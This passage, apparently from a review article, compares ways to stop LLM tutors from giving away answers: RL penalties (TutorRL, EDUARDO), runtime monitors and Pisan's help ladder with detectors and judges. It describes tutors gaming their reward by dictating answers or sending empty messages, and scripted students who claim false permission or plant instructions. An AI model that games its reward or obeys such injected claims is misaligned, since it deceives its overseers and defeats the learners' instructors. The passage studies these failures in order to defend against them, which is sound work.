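| Multi-turn DPO | 35.6% | 16.4 |
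| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |
| TutorRL, stricter rule, λ = 1 | 5.3% | 12.6 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 2.6% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 0.9% | 4.3 |

Training without a penalty tripled the leakage rate, even though the prompt still told the tutor not to reveal the answer. With λ at 0.75, the tutor leaked about a third as often as the untrained model, and its students gained more than twice as much. With λ at 1.5, it leaked in about one conversation in 19, and its students still gained nearly twice as much as the untrained model's.

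The tutor trained with λ at 1 leaked nearly eight points more than the one at 0.75 and helped its students slightly less, so leakage did not fall steadily as λ rose. With 500 test problems, chance in the test is unlikely to explain the difference in leakage. Variation between training runs could well explain it, because the table has only one result for each setting and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can be unstable. A developer therefore can't choose a leakage rate by setting λ and has to train several tutors and measure them. This is affordable at this scale because one run took about 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost roughly $400.

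The two methods that needed less compute, fine-tuning and multi-turn DPO, produced tutors that leaked more than the untrained model. Fine-tuning used only conversations that the judge had accepted, and multi-turn DPO used pairs of whole conversations ranked by the same reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues take this as evidence for having the tutor practise during training instead of learning from a fixed set of conversations.

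LearnLM, a family of Google models trained partly on human preferences about tutoring, leaked least but barely helped the student model. It may have been too reluctant to give direct guidance. Similarly, when the researchers removed the solve rate from TutorRL's stricter reward, leaks fell to 3.4%, but the gain was only 7.6 points, less than with no training. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) reports that Google has since built LearnLM's abilities into its general Gemini models, starting with the 2.5 series, and no longer offers a separate current version.

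Larger models without this training often leaked the answer more, despite being instructed not to. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 leaked it in 41.9% of conversations, the 72-billion-parameter version in 61.0%, DeepSeek V3 in 46.6% and GPT-4o in 35.2%. Their students also gained more, improving by 29 to 39 points. This may be partly because stronger models more often have a correct solution to give away. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

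A different model, Gemma 3 27B, judged leaks in the test, so a tutor that had only learned to fool the training judge would be less likely to score well. But both judges used the same written instructions, so both could miss a type of leak that the instructions describe poorly.

One of the paper's examples of good guidance, from the tutor trained with λ at 0.75, shows how hard such judgments are. A student means to press the x² key on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The problem asks what the right key would have given. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor leads the student to 81, says that 81 is the correct answer, adds "But remember, we're not giving the answer away" and then asks for the answer. The tutor is wrong about 81, and if it had been right, it would have given the answer away. That makes the conversation an odd example of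 withholding, though a single conversation doesn't show how common such replies are.

### Effects on other abilities

Training a model to teach can make it worse at other things. Adak and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues reduced factual accuracy and weakened reasoning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH500 (competition level).

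| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| TutorRL, stricter rule, λ = 1 | 77.3% | 86.1% | 73.6% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 78.0% | 87.0% | 76.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.3% | 79.5% | 66.0% |

TutorRL lost less than two points on each test, while supervised fine-tuning lost more than seven on GSM8K and more than nine on MATH500. On the problem-solving task in MathTutorBench, a separate set of tests for tutors, the untrained model solved 87% of the problems, while two other versions of TutorRL solved 79% (λ = 0.75) and 83% (λ = 1.25). These tutors may have lost some skill, or they may sometimes withhold answers when they should give them, which would be a form of over-blocking.

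TutorRL's training and main test used a single student model, whose prompt tells it to collaborate with the teacher. When Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tried simulated students who pressed for the answer, TutorRL's leakage rate reached 85% of conversations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used no real students in their experiments. Their solve rate measures whether the student model can finish one problem while rereading the conversation about it. They point out that a true measure of learning would test later whether the student can apply what they learned to something new.

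## Can a better measure of learning remove the need for a penalty?

TutorRL needs a penalty largely because its student model retakes the same problem with the tutor's messages still in view, which rewards the tutor for stating the answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TutorRL, tried to remove this incentive by changing how the student is tested. Under their training recipe, EDUARDO, telling the answer earns no more reward than teaching. The tutor often told the answer anyway, so they still needed a penalty, though a simpler one.

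### A new problem, without the tutor's words

EDUARDO tests the student on a problem that the tutor has not helped with. In one example, the tutor helps the student find m² − 2m + 1, where m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. The student doesn't need to solve for m, because the equation implies that m² − 2m is 7, so the answer is 8. The test then asks for r² − 5r + 10, where r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. The same method gives 14, but remembering the earlier answer doesn't help.

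Macina and colleagues built 8,671 such pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each original problem with new numbers or a new story, then solved the new version in a fresh context. The researchers kept the version only if the two answers agreed. They had the student model, again Llama 3.1 8B, attempt both problems 16 times without help, and rejected new versions that the student solved more than 75% of the time or that differed too much in difficulty from the original. On average, the student solved 29% of the originals and 28% of the new versions.

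Before the test, EDUARDO also replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)", so the student can refer only to their own messages. The tutor can then raise the score only by getting the student to write something that helps with the next problem. The idea comes from research suggesting that people retain more of what they work out and write than of what they read.

### From test results to a reward

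The reward starts from the student's gain on the new problem:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

Each solve rate comes from 16 attempts. Dividing the change by the room for improvement gives a gain of 0.5 both for going from 20% to 60% and for going from 60% to 80%. If the student does worse after the conversation, the gain is just the difference between the two solve rates.

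The conversation must then pass two gates. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges each gate three times, and the majority decides. To pass the correctness gate, the tutor must say nothing mathematically wrong and leave no student mistake uncorrected. The second gate checks whether the tutor gives away the solution. A tutor fails it by stating the final answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, or laying out so much of the solution that only arithmetic remains. Hints phrased as questions also count, so a tutor that opens with "what do you get when you factor out x?" has named the method.

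The full reward is

- gain × length discount, if both gates pass and the gain is positive
- gain, if both gates pass and the gain is zero or negative
- −0.2, if either gate fails

The length discount is 1 as long as each turn stays within 150 tokens of visible text and 512 tokens of private reasoning, and it shrinks beyond those limits. For instance, if every tutor message were 225 tokens long, the discount would be 0.8.

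The following three conversations are about the problem with m, and all three tutors keep their messages short. The student model solved the matching test problem in 6 of its 16 unaided attempts. That is the real figure for this pair, but the other numbers are invented.

| Conversation | Solved after | Gain | Reward without gates | Reward with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor asks what the equation says about m² − 2m; student works it out | 11 of 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
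| Tutor explains everything; student replies "thanks" | 6 of 16 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Tutor explains everything; student writes the explanation out again | 11 of 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Under TutorRL's test, both tutors that explained everything would do very well, because the student could copy the 8. The new test gives the second tutor no credit, but it cannot distinguish the third from the first, because the student's notes contain the same useful idea in both conversations, whoever thought of it. During development, Macina and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem, in which the tutor stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it. They also saw tutors send messages with no content and get credit for the gain that the student made alone. The correctness gate also rejects tutors that dictate what the student should write or never engage with the problem.

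The −0.2 is still a penalty, and it resembles TutorRL's stricter rule, which also gave every rejected conversation a fixed negative reward. But its size matters much less than the size of λ did. TutorRL's λ had to exceed the advantage of telling divided by the share of leaks the judge caught. If telling and teaching produce the same gain, that advantage is zero, and any penalty will favour teaching as long as the judge rejects leaks more often than good conversations. Macina and colleagues accordingly used −0.2 for every model they trained.

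### Removing one part at a time

Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, leaving out one part of the recipe each time to see what that part does. They tested each version on 494 new problems and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge leaks. The last column separately shows how often a reward model trained on tutoring data scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's in the *MathDial* conversations.

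| Training | Gain on the new problem | Conversations with a leak | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The two tutors' gains are indistinguishable, since each has a margin of error of about 0.04, but their leakage rates clearly differ, at 31% and 61% of conversations. A developer who looked only at measured learning would have no reason to prefer the tutor that leaks less. The student model seems to reach a gain of about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it.

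Removing the extra reward for leaking was not enough to stop it. If conversations with and without a leak score the same on average, training favours neither, and the tutor keeps whatever habit it started with. In the ungated run, the tutor leaked answers despite an explicit instruction in its prompt never to state the final answer first.

Testing the student on the same problem raised leakage to 47% even with the gates in place. This is probably because a student that has repeated the tutor's answer can copy it from its own notes, so leaking is rewarded again whenever the judge misses it.

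The 13% for the tutor trained without hiding is misleading as evidence that hiding the tutor's words causes leaks. In 27% of this tutor's turns, its private reasoning ran past the token limit and the student received an empty message, which cannot leak anything. Another limit cut off 40% of its conversations before they finished, leaving fewer chances for a leak.

The untrained model has the same problem, but worse. It leaked in only 17% of conversations, but 70% of its messages were empty, so it is impossible to tell whether the ungated tutor learned to leak more or merely became able to finish its messages. Each row also comes from one training run, at one model size. The gap between 31% and 61% is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, but another training run might give a different gap.

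### Larger models

Macina and colleagues applied the same settings to four models from the Qwen family.

| Model size | Leaks before training | Leaks after | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17% (unreliable) | 31% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 9 billion | 23% (unreliable) | 25% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 98% | 32% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 27 billion | 9% | 9% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Leak rates are again shares of conversations. The recipe clearly reduced leaks only for the 14-billion-parameter model, which belongs to an older generation and leaked almost every time before training. Such a high starting rate makes training harder, because training compared groups of 16 conversations about the same problem. If each conversation has an independent 98% chance of leaking, about 72% of groups contain no acceptable conversation. Every conversation in such a group gets −0.2, so the tutor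 learns nothing from it. This is still better than TutorRL's version with λ, where the tutor can learn from a group of rejected conversations to prefer the most helpful leak.

The largest model already withheld answers fairly well, and training did not improve it. Two Google models with no EDUARDO training did slightly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the judge, leaked in 5% of conversations, and Gemini 3.6 Flash leaked in 7%. So the training can reduce a very leaky model to roughly one leak in three conversations, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a good model leak less than a prompt does.

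### Tests outside the training setup

The tutors improved more on general teaching quality. In the *MathDial* test, the reward model scored the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's reply above the human teacher's 38% of the time, and the trained model's reply 82% of the time. For the largest model, the figure rose from 82% to 89%, while for the 14-billion-parameter model it barely changed. On a second set of conversations, from the learning platform Eedi, the largest model's figure fell from 84% to 82%. The tutors' training did not use this reward model, but the reward model was itself trained to score hints above answers, so a high score partly reflects withholding.

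In a more demanding test by Zhang and colleagues, a model takes over a real tutoring session at a moment that teachers have marked. The test also measures whether the tutor supports students when they need it, for example by breaking a problem into parts, and pushes for rigour when they are ready, for example by asking them to explain a correct answer. Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these moments with a different student model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are for avoiding too much help.

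| Tutor | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 27-billion-parameter model | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| The same model after EDUARDO | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

With the simple prompt, EDUARDO's tutor scores slightly higher than the others. But the detailed prompt alone improved the untrained model more than the training did, and with that prompt both commercial models scored higher than EDUARDO's tutor. Training and prompting together worked better than either one alone, which suggests that they teach the model partly different things. The scores for pushing for rigour show a similar pattern. EDUARDO raised the score from 0.31 to 0.44 with the simple prompt, while the detailed prompt raised the untrained model's score to 0.60 and Claude Opus 4.8's to 0.92.

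With the simple prompt, the trained tutor also used far fewer tokens of private reasoning, about 155 per turn compared with about 970 for the untrained model. The length discount encouraged some of this reduction, though it has no effect below 512 tokens.

Macina and colleagues also classified the largest model's moves in these sessions before and after training. Explaining fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected from the gates. Asking the student to justify their reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the reward has no term for it. In one session, a student has to say which of two sequences is arithmetic. The untrained model explains that Katie's sequence adds 2 each time while Tom's doubles, and tells the student to select the answer. The trained tutor asks for the key difference between the two sequences, and the student gives the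 same explanation.

Training also made the tutor stop setting work for the student to do alone, which fell to 0.0% of its moves. A good teacher withdraws help as the student improves, but the benefit appears over several problems, and each training conversation covers only one. Within that conversation, independent work takes up a turn the tutor could use to get the student to write something useful for the test. Training on a better measure of learning on the next problem can therefore still make a tutor worse at preparing students to work without its help.

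### Why TutorRL leaks so much more in this test

Macina and colleagues tested TutorRL on the same 494 problems, and it leaked the answer in 83% of conversations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported leak rates between 5% and 25% for the versions they trained with a penalty. Student persistence cannot explain the difference, because the students in Macina and colleagues' test, unlike those in Zhao and colleagues' tests, were not pressing for the answer.

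The untrained model that TutorRL started from is the same in both papers, but its leakage rate rose from 29.3% in one to 93% in the other. Most of the increase must therefore come from the test rather than from a problem in TutorRL's training.

The definition of a leak probably matters most. The judge in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test rejects a tutor that gives the full answer at the start or works through the whole solution without involving the student, but it allows a tutor to explain parts in more detail when the student is stuck. EDUARDO's rule also counts naming the method too early, or hiding a key step in a question, as a leak. In the calculator problem that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good guidance, the tutor says that the original number must be 9² and asks the student to calculate it. EDUARDO's stricter rule would probably count that as doing the key step.

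The tests differ in other ways too. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger judge than Gemma 3 27B and may detect leaks that the older model missed. Conversations could include up to 11 tutor messages instead of about 8, which gives a tutor more chances to leak the answer. The prompts also differed, and TutorRL may withhold less reliably under instructions it was not trained with. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

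The new test also shows a smaller effect from training. In the original test, the best-performing penalties cut leaks by well over half, but here TutorRL leaks only about a tenth less than its untrained base. It may have learned mainly to avoid the kinds of leak that its own judge rejected. The measured benefit to students shrinks as well. On the new problem with the tutor's words hidden, TutorRL's students gained 0.13 and the untrained model's gained 0.14, so there is no sign that its training helped them beyond the problem they had discussed.

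### What a simulated student leaves out

All of these gains were made by a language model. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the "competence paradox" of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone who is not. The model cannot forget methods it has learned, so its mistakes may look like an expert's slips rather than a beginner's consistent misunderstandings. EDUARDO avoids some of this by using a small model that makes real mistakes without being told to act confused, though they are still a language model's mistakes. If Llama often fails to use methods it has learned, a tutor may learn to prompt it to use them, which is different from teaching a child something new.

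*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee et al., 2026) compared simulated students with middle-school pupils in real online tutoring sessions. GPT-4.1 wrote the pupil's next message, using a student prompt adapted from TutorRL's. It was right too often, and when the real pupil had made an error, it made the same one only 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real sessions resembled pupils more closely in most respects, but still matched their errors at most 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 is much better at mathematics than EDUARDO's student, so these exact figures do not apply to that student.

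The real pupils also wrote only about four words per message, often just "yes". This finding bears more directly on EDUARDO, whose test depends on the student writing down reasoning that it can use later. Such a test would have almost nothing to measure if a pupil thought hard but typed only "8", and far more if a talkative language model wrote a full page of notes.

The choice of simulated student can change the tutor that training produces. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained chess tutors with two kinds of simulated student: a small model trained on real players' games, and GPT-5.4 prompted to play a student. Competitive players then checked the tutors' advice for misleading errors. They found none in 90.5% of replies from the tutor trained with the small model, 71.6% from the one trained with GPT-5.4, and 75.7% from a tutor with no reinforcement learning. The comparison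 doesn't isolate the effect of the student, because the best tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style. Still, the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the one with no reinforcement learning.

Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor trained with a simulated student can adapt to ways of talking or rates of learning that real students do not have. If the same simulated student is also used to test the tutor, the results will look good anyway. Macina and colleagues recognise this and base their claims about teaching quality on the outside tests, but those also rely on language models as judges and cover only mathematics.

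Transfer can be tested with real pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms that looked at how pupils who had received help answered the first question of the next unit, which was on a different topic. EDUARDO has not yet had a trial of this kind.

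## How does a runtime contract withhold an answer?

All of the trained tutors still leaked some answers, and their training could not guarantee that they would stop. A runtime contract, like the one in Pisan's programming tutor, leaves the model unchanged and controls what reaches the student, an idea much older than language models.

### Monitors in computer security

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) warned that a malicious user could write a program to subvert such a machine, and that adding security to an existing system would not prevent this. Security engineers responded with the reference monitor, a component that must check every attempt to use a file or other resource, resist tampering and be simple enough to test thoroughly.

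Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before it breaks a rule. A rule is a safety property if every forbidden run of the program has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and halt the program if it then tries to send a message.

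For a tutor, "never send a block of solution code" is a safety property, because the tutor cannot take the code back once it is sent. The requirement that the student eventually get useful help is not a safety property, because the next reply could still provide that help, however unhelpful the conversation has been. There is therefore never a point at which the monitor should step in to enforce it.

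A monitor also can't exactly enforce the rule a tutor's developer cares about most, which is that the student must not be able to work out the answer from the replies. Schneider calls this kind of rule information flow. Whether a message gives something away depends partly on what the sender would have written in other circumstances. If a tutor writes "check that again" only when the student is wrong, leaving the phrase out confirms a right answer. A monitor has access only to the actual conversation, so to prevent the leak it must enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless behaviour.

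In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that behaviour which already obeyed the rule keeps the same effect. A tutor's monitor would leak answers if it were unsound and block permitted replies if it were not transparent.

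Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce more than safety properties, by holding actions back until the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable and then releasing it. Suppose a tutor may point to a mistake only if the same reply also asks a question. A monitor that could only halt the reply would have to cut it off at the first mention of the mistake, in case the question never came, while one that holds the draft can check the whole reply first. This doesn't work for every action, since a monitor can't hold back an email and also wait for the response to it, but holding a chat reply adds only a short delay.

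The proofs also require a rule that a program can decide. A program can recognise most blocks of C++ code, but no program can reliably decide whether a sentence gives away a bug. The formal guarantees therefore cover only part of what a tutor has to withhold. (They fit more easily where the monitor checks an AI agent's calls to tools, as Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) propose in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.)

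### The help ladder

Pisan's tutor is for students learning to write data structures in C++. It sorts help into eight levels, and the contract for each turn sets the highest level the reply may use.

| Rung | What the tutor may do |
|---|---|
| H0 | Respond to the student and offer encouragement |
| H1 | Explain what the problem is asking |
| H2 | Name the idea that applies, or say which slide or definition covers it |
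| H3 | Prompt the student towards the next step with a question |
| H4 | Outline the approach in plain language |
| H5 | Solve a different problem as a worked example |
| H6 | Provide pseudocode, leaving gaps for the important lines |
| H7 | Give the complete solution |

The rungs up to H4 allow no code, and H7 is available only if an instructor switches it on. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) found that checks on single replies let through a worked solution to a near-identical practice problem, so H5 may reveal more than its position suggests.

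### Setting the ceiling from trusted state

The ceiling is set by ordinary code that contains no language model, which Pisan calls the policy core. It has no access to the student's messages and works from trusted state, mainly the student's mastery record for each learning goal. It raises the ceiling when mastery is low, so that a struggling student gets more help, and lowers it when mastery is high, so that a stronger student does more of the work. If a question involves several goals, the policy core uses the highest of their ceilings.

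Several rules then adjust the result. If a student shows buggy code and asks for help, the ceiling is at least H4. If the student is taking an exam on the goal, the ceiling drops almost to zero. An instructor can raise the ceiling to H7, but not during an exam. A restriction for misconduct comes last, so no other rule can lift that restriction. Bluntly demanding the solution does not lower the ceiling.

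The main benefit is that students cannot change the policy core's decision by arguing. One of Pisan's scripted test students claims that a teaching assistant has approved full answers. If only a prompt set the limit, the outcome would depend on whether the tutor model accepted this claim. The claim has no effect on the policy core because the records contain no such permission. Kadir's release check similarly allows a full answer only if an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's own policy authorises one for the current problem. *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026) takes the permitted hint level from a library of questions that instructors maintain.

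Keeping the model out of this decision also makes the decision testable. A developer can run the policy core on every combination of mastery, exam and instructor setting, and a later change to the prompt cannot alter the result. More than 500 automatic tests check Pisan's system whenever its code changes. One confirms that the policy core imports nothing that could carry student text. Another confirms that only one component can write to the learner's records. This restriction is close to Schneider's requirement that a program be unable to alter its monitor's state.

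In practice, the ceiling is not completely separate from student text. A mastery record cannot show that a student has just pasted in broken code, so the H4 minimum depends on a small model, the pre-classifier, that labels each message. A student with a low ceiling could raise it to H4 by pasting in somebody else's broken program. The damage is limited, because the pre-classifier can output only a few fixed labels and H4 still excludes code. The mastery record depends partly on exams, and weaker students get more help, so a student could in principle fail on purpose to get a higher ceiling, but would then not move on to later goals.

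*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes CoMeT, a Python tutor that adjusts its help to what the learner writes. CoMeT raises the level of help by one each time the learner fails to use it, and returns to the lowest level when they do. After a fixed number of levels, it gives the answer to that one decision and moves on. In a study with 131 adults, CoMeT gave away the full answer in one session in 16, compared with one in six for a tutor designed only to ask questions. So a tutor can respond to what learners write without giving away the full answer more often than one designed only to ask questions. But a learner who keeps replying "just write it" eventually gets what they want from CoMeT, and students with homework due may have more reason to try this than the adults in the study.

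A reply can still break a limit that was set from trusted state. *SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor in which a script compares the concepts a question requires with the student's mastery record. If the student has mastered them all, a model answers directly; otherwise, a model asks guiding questions. When the test messages tried to extract the answer, all 11 models withheld it more often with this script than with a prompt alone, by margins ranging from about one percentage point to more than 90. The script only chooses between answering and teaching. A model then writes the reply with the manipulative message still in its prompt, and the smaller models often gave the answer anyway, probably because they are worse at following instructions. A runtime contract therefore needs a check on the finished reply.

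### One request, step by step

Suppose a student writes a C++ loop that runs while `i <= v.size()`, where `v` is a list of numbers. C++ counts positions from zero, so a list of three numbers has positions 0, 1 and 2. The loop continues to position 3, and the program crashes. The student pastes in the code and asks what is wrong. This example is invented, but it follows the steps of Pisan's system.

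The software first checks the system's spending limits and whether the student is in an exam. The pre-classifier then receives the message between markers, with an instruction to treat everything inside them as data. It labels the message as a genuine question, identifies the learning goal and flags that the message contains code. The software then runs a conduct check and searches the course slides, lecture transcripts, textbook and assignments for relevant passages.

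The policy core now sets the ceiling. The student's record shows high mastery of lists, which alone would allow only H2, but the ceiling rises to H4 because the student has shown buggy code. After a check that the student has met the prerequisites, another small model suggests one teaching move, perhaps asking the student to predict what the loop will do. This suggestion can influence how the reply begins but cannot raise the ceiling.

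The tutor model writes a draft only after that. Its prompt ends with the contract, written as instructions that state the limit the later checks enforce. Suppose the model still writes, "You used less-than-or-equal where you need less-than."

The detector, which is ordinary code, checks the draft first. It looks for solution code, including code that the model has disguised in an encoding such as base64, a trick that had worked on the tutor in real use. In its normal mode, the detector allows short snippets and pseudocode with blanks. When the ceiling allows no code, a strict mode removes even the first line of a function. As a reply streams out, the detector holds each code block until it is complete, then releases it or replaces it with a sentence, much as Ligatti and colleagues' monitors hold actions until they can judge them. The detector would have removed a corrected loop, but this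 draft passes because it reveals the bug in words.

The next check is an LLM judge, which runs only on turns that the system classifies as risky. This turn counts as risky because it involves code, which the ceiling does not allow. The judge receives the contract, the draft and the retrieved course material, but not the student's message, so the student cannot write instructions to it. It can allow the draft, send it back for revision or block it, and it must name the rule and give a one-sentence reason. Here the judge sends the draft back because the draft names the bug.

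Because the judge doesn't see the student's message, it cannot distinguish a draft that reveals the bug from one that confirms what the student already found. If the student had asked, "Should this be less-than?", a draft confirming it would give nothing away, but the judge would see the same sentence as if the tutor had found the bug.

The tutor model gets one chance to rewrite the reply, with the violation named in its instructions. It might write, "Look at the condition in your loop. If the list has three numbers, what is the last value of `i`, and is there anything at that position?" The student now knows where to look but still has to find the mistake.

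If the detector flags the rewrite, the system sends a ready-made pointer as a fallback. Pisan does not describe a second review by the judge. Without one, a rewrite that named the bug again in slightly different words could reach the student, because it would contain no code for the detector to find. The system logs every turn, and a stronger model reviews the risky ones each night. This review helps the developer find such leaks, but only after the student has received them.

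### Finding and fixing the failures

The checks also have to stop the right replies. Pisan tested this by running four scripted students against the live tutor: one who is honestly stuck, one who keeps demanding code, one who falsely claims to have permission, and one who tries to plant instructions for the model. For the honest requests, Pisan counted how often the judge sent the first draft back. In the tests under pressure, a stronger model judged whether each reply had stayed within its ceiling. The pass mark was 95%.

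Pisan counts it as over-blocking when the contract sends back a draft written for an honest request, even though the student still gets a reply. The concern about strictness is reasonable, since Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's guardrails when given the option.

| Run | Honest requests sent back for revision | Replies within the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
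| First | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% after correction |
| Second | 43% | 96% |
| Third | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

In the first run, the tutor seemed too strict with honest students and too lax with the rest. This was partly a measurement error, because the reviewing model had not received the course material behind the tutor's replies and so treated every legitimate citation as unsupported. These mistakes accounted for half of the 46% of replies that seemed to break the ceiling, which puts the true compliance rate at about 77%. Pisan corrected the error by saving the retrieved material and giving it to the reviewer.

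The genuine breaches were code fragments. Under pressure, the tutor model produced function signatures and templates with blanks, which were too short or incomplete for the detector to remove. Pisan added the strict mode to catch them.

The judge applied the rules correctly to the honest students, but the ceiling for students with high mastery was so low that any useful hint about a bug exceeded it. Pisan therefore introduced the H4 minimum for students who show buggy code.

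In the second run, compliance rose to 96%, but the judge still sent back 43% of honest requests. The system had not recorded why, so Pisan began saving the judge's reason for each rejection. Two-thirds of the remaining rejections involved invented citations. The contract required the tutor to support every claim about the course with retrieved material, and when the search found nothing relevant, the model made up a plausible source. The contract now lets it cite only what the search returned on that turn. In the other third, the reply contained code. The pre-classifier had labelled "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question rather than an attempt, so the H4 minimum had not applied. Pisan extended the minimum to every turn that involves code.

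The next problem was the one in the example, where the tutor obeyed the ban on code but named the exact bug in prose. Pisan changed the instructions for the lower rungs to have the tutor point to the right area and ask one leading question, without naming the bug, the wrong symbol or the fix. The judge then sent back one more honest reply for stating, without a source, what a standard C++ function returns. Pisan exempted general programming facts from the citation rule, and the final run had no failures of either kind.

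Pisan expects other systems that withhold answers to show the same progression from obvious failures to subtle ones. They may well do so, since any process that removes the obvious failures first leaves the subtle ones until last. The first run is more informative because the policy core, detector and judge were already working together, yet nearly a quarter of replies broke the ceiling and the judge sent back three in seven honest requests. Most of the later success came from correcting the rules.

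Some of the corrections also changed what counted as a failure. Raising the ceiling and exempting general facts allowed replies that the earlier rules, which were too strict, had rejected. The fall from 43% to 0% therefore reflects looser rules as well as better replies.

### How strong is the evidence?

Pisan also reports that no solution code reached a student, which was a separate criterion for passing. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the test counts only solutions that the detector recognises, which the detector is meant to remove. A count of zero shows that the software carries out its rule, but the count would miss any solution the detector did not recognise.

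The other results come from very few replies. Each run had about two dozen turns, so 96% compliance means roughly one failure. Even the perfect final score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 12%, because a system with that failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 24 independent turns without a failure (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

The evidence on honest requests is even weaker. The 43% figure and Pisan's split of the failures into two-thirds and one-third both fit three requests out of seven. With seven requests, a run without failures is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 35%. Pisan would have needed 59 honest requests in a row without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the judge sends back fewer than 5% of them.

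Even these calculations are generous because they treat the final run as a fresh test. Pisan used the same kinds of scripted student throughout and designed the fixes around the failures they exposed, so the tutor should do better on these scripts than on new ones. Pisan also marked every goal as mastered in advance so that no turn was diverted into an exam. Since high mastery lowers the ceiling, the runs provide little evidence about struggling students, for whom the contract may allow some code and the judge has to decide how much is too much. Kadir has tested a similar release check on far more replies.

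No real students took part in Pisan's runs, but Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, analysed 31 conversations between students on a university Python course and PeteChat, an AI tutor that did not yet have guardrails. About 13% of the students' messages tested the tutor's limits, rising to 22% when the students were working on homework. At that rate, 1,000 homework messages would include about 220 such attempts, roughly nine times the number of turns in one of Pisan's runs, and students could invent approaches that no script contains.

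Nobody has tested a trained tutor such as TutorRL on the scripts Pisan used, or run Pisan's tutor model on them with the instructions but without the checks. The contract works partly as a prompt, and two of the fixes changed its wording, so it is not known how much of the final score comes from enforcement and how much from clearer instructions.

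## What does a runtime check miss, and what does it cost?

Pisan's runs were too short to show how often a runtime check misses a leak or spoils a good reply. Kadir measured both on hundreds of replies, using a similar system for tutoring on problems with a known solution. The checks stopped most of the leaks that automatic judges detected, but in the largest test they did so by replacing nearly everything the model wrote. Human raters also found many leaks that the automatic judges missed.

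### Five contracts and one rule

Before the model writes anything, software outside it chooses one of five contracts for the reply.

| Contract | What the reply may do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Ask for the student's next step, without giving numbers or procedures from the solution |
| A1 | Point to a smaller goal or a useful distinction, without the decisive calculation |
| A2 | State a concept without applying it to the numbers in the problem |
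| A3 | Name a procedure and leave the student to carry it out |
| A4 | Give a worked answer, if a trusted record permits it for this problem |

The same sentence can be a leak under A0 and a good reply under A3. Kadir also defines a leak broadly, to include stating the answer, doing the decisive calculation, or narrowing the problem so much that the student no longer has to work out the key step.

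The model then drafts a reply, and a single function decides what the student receives:

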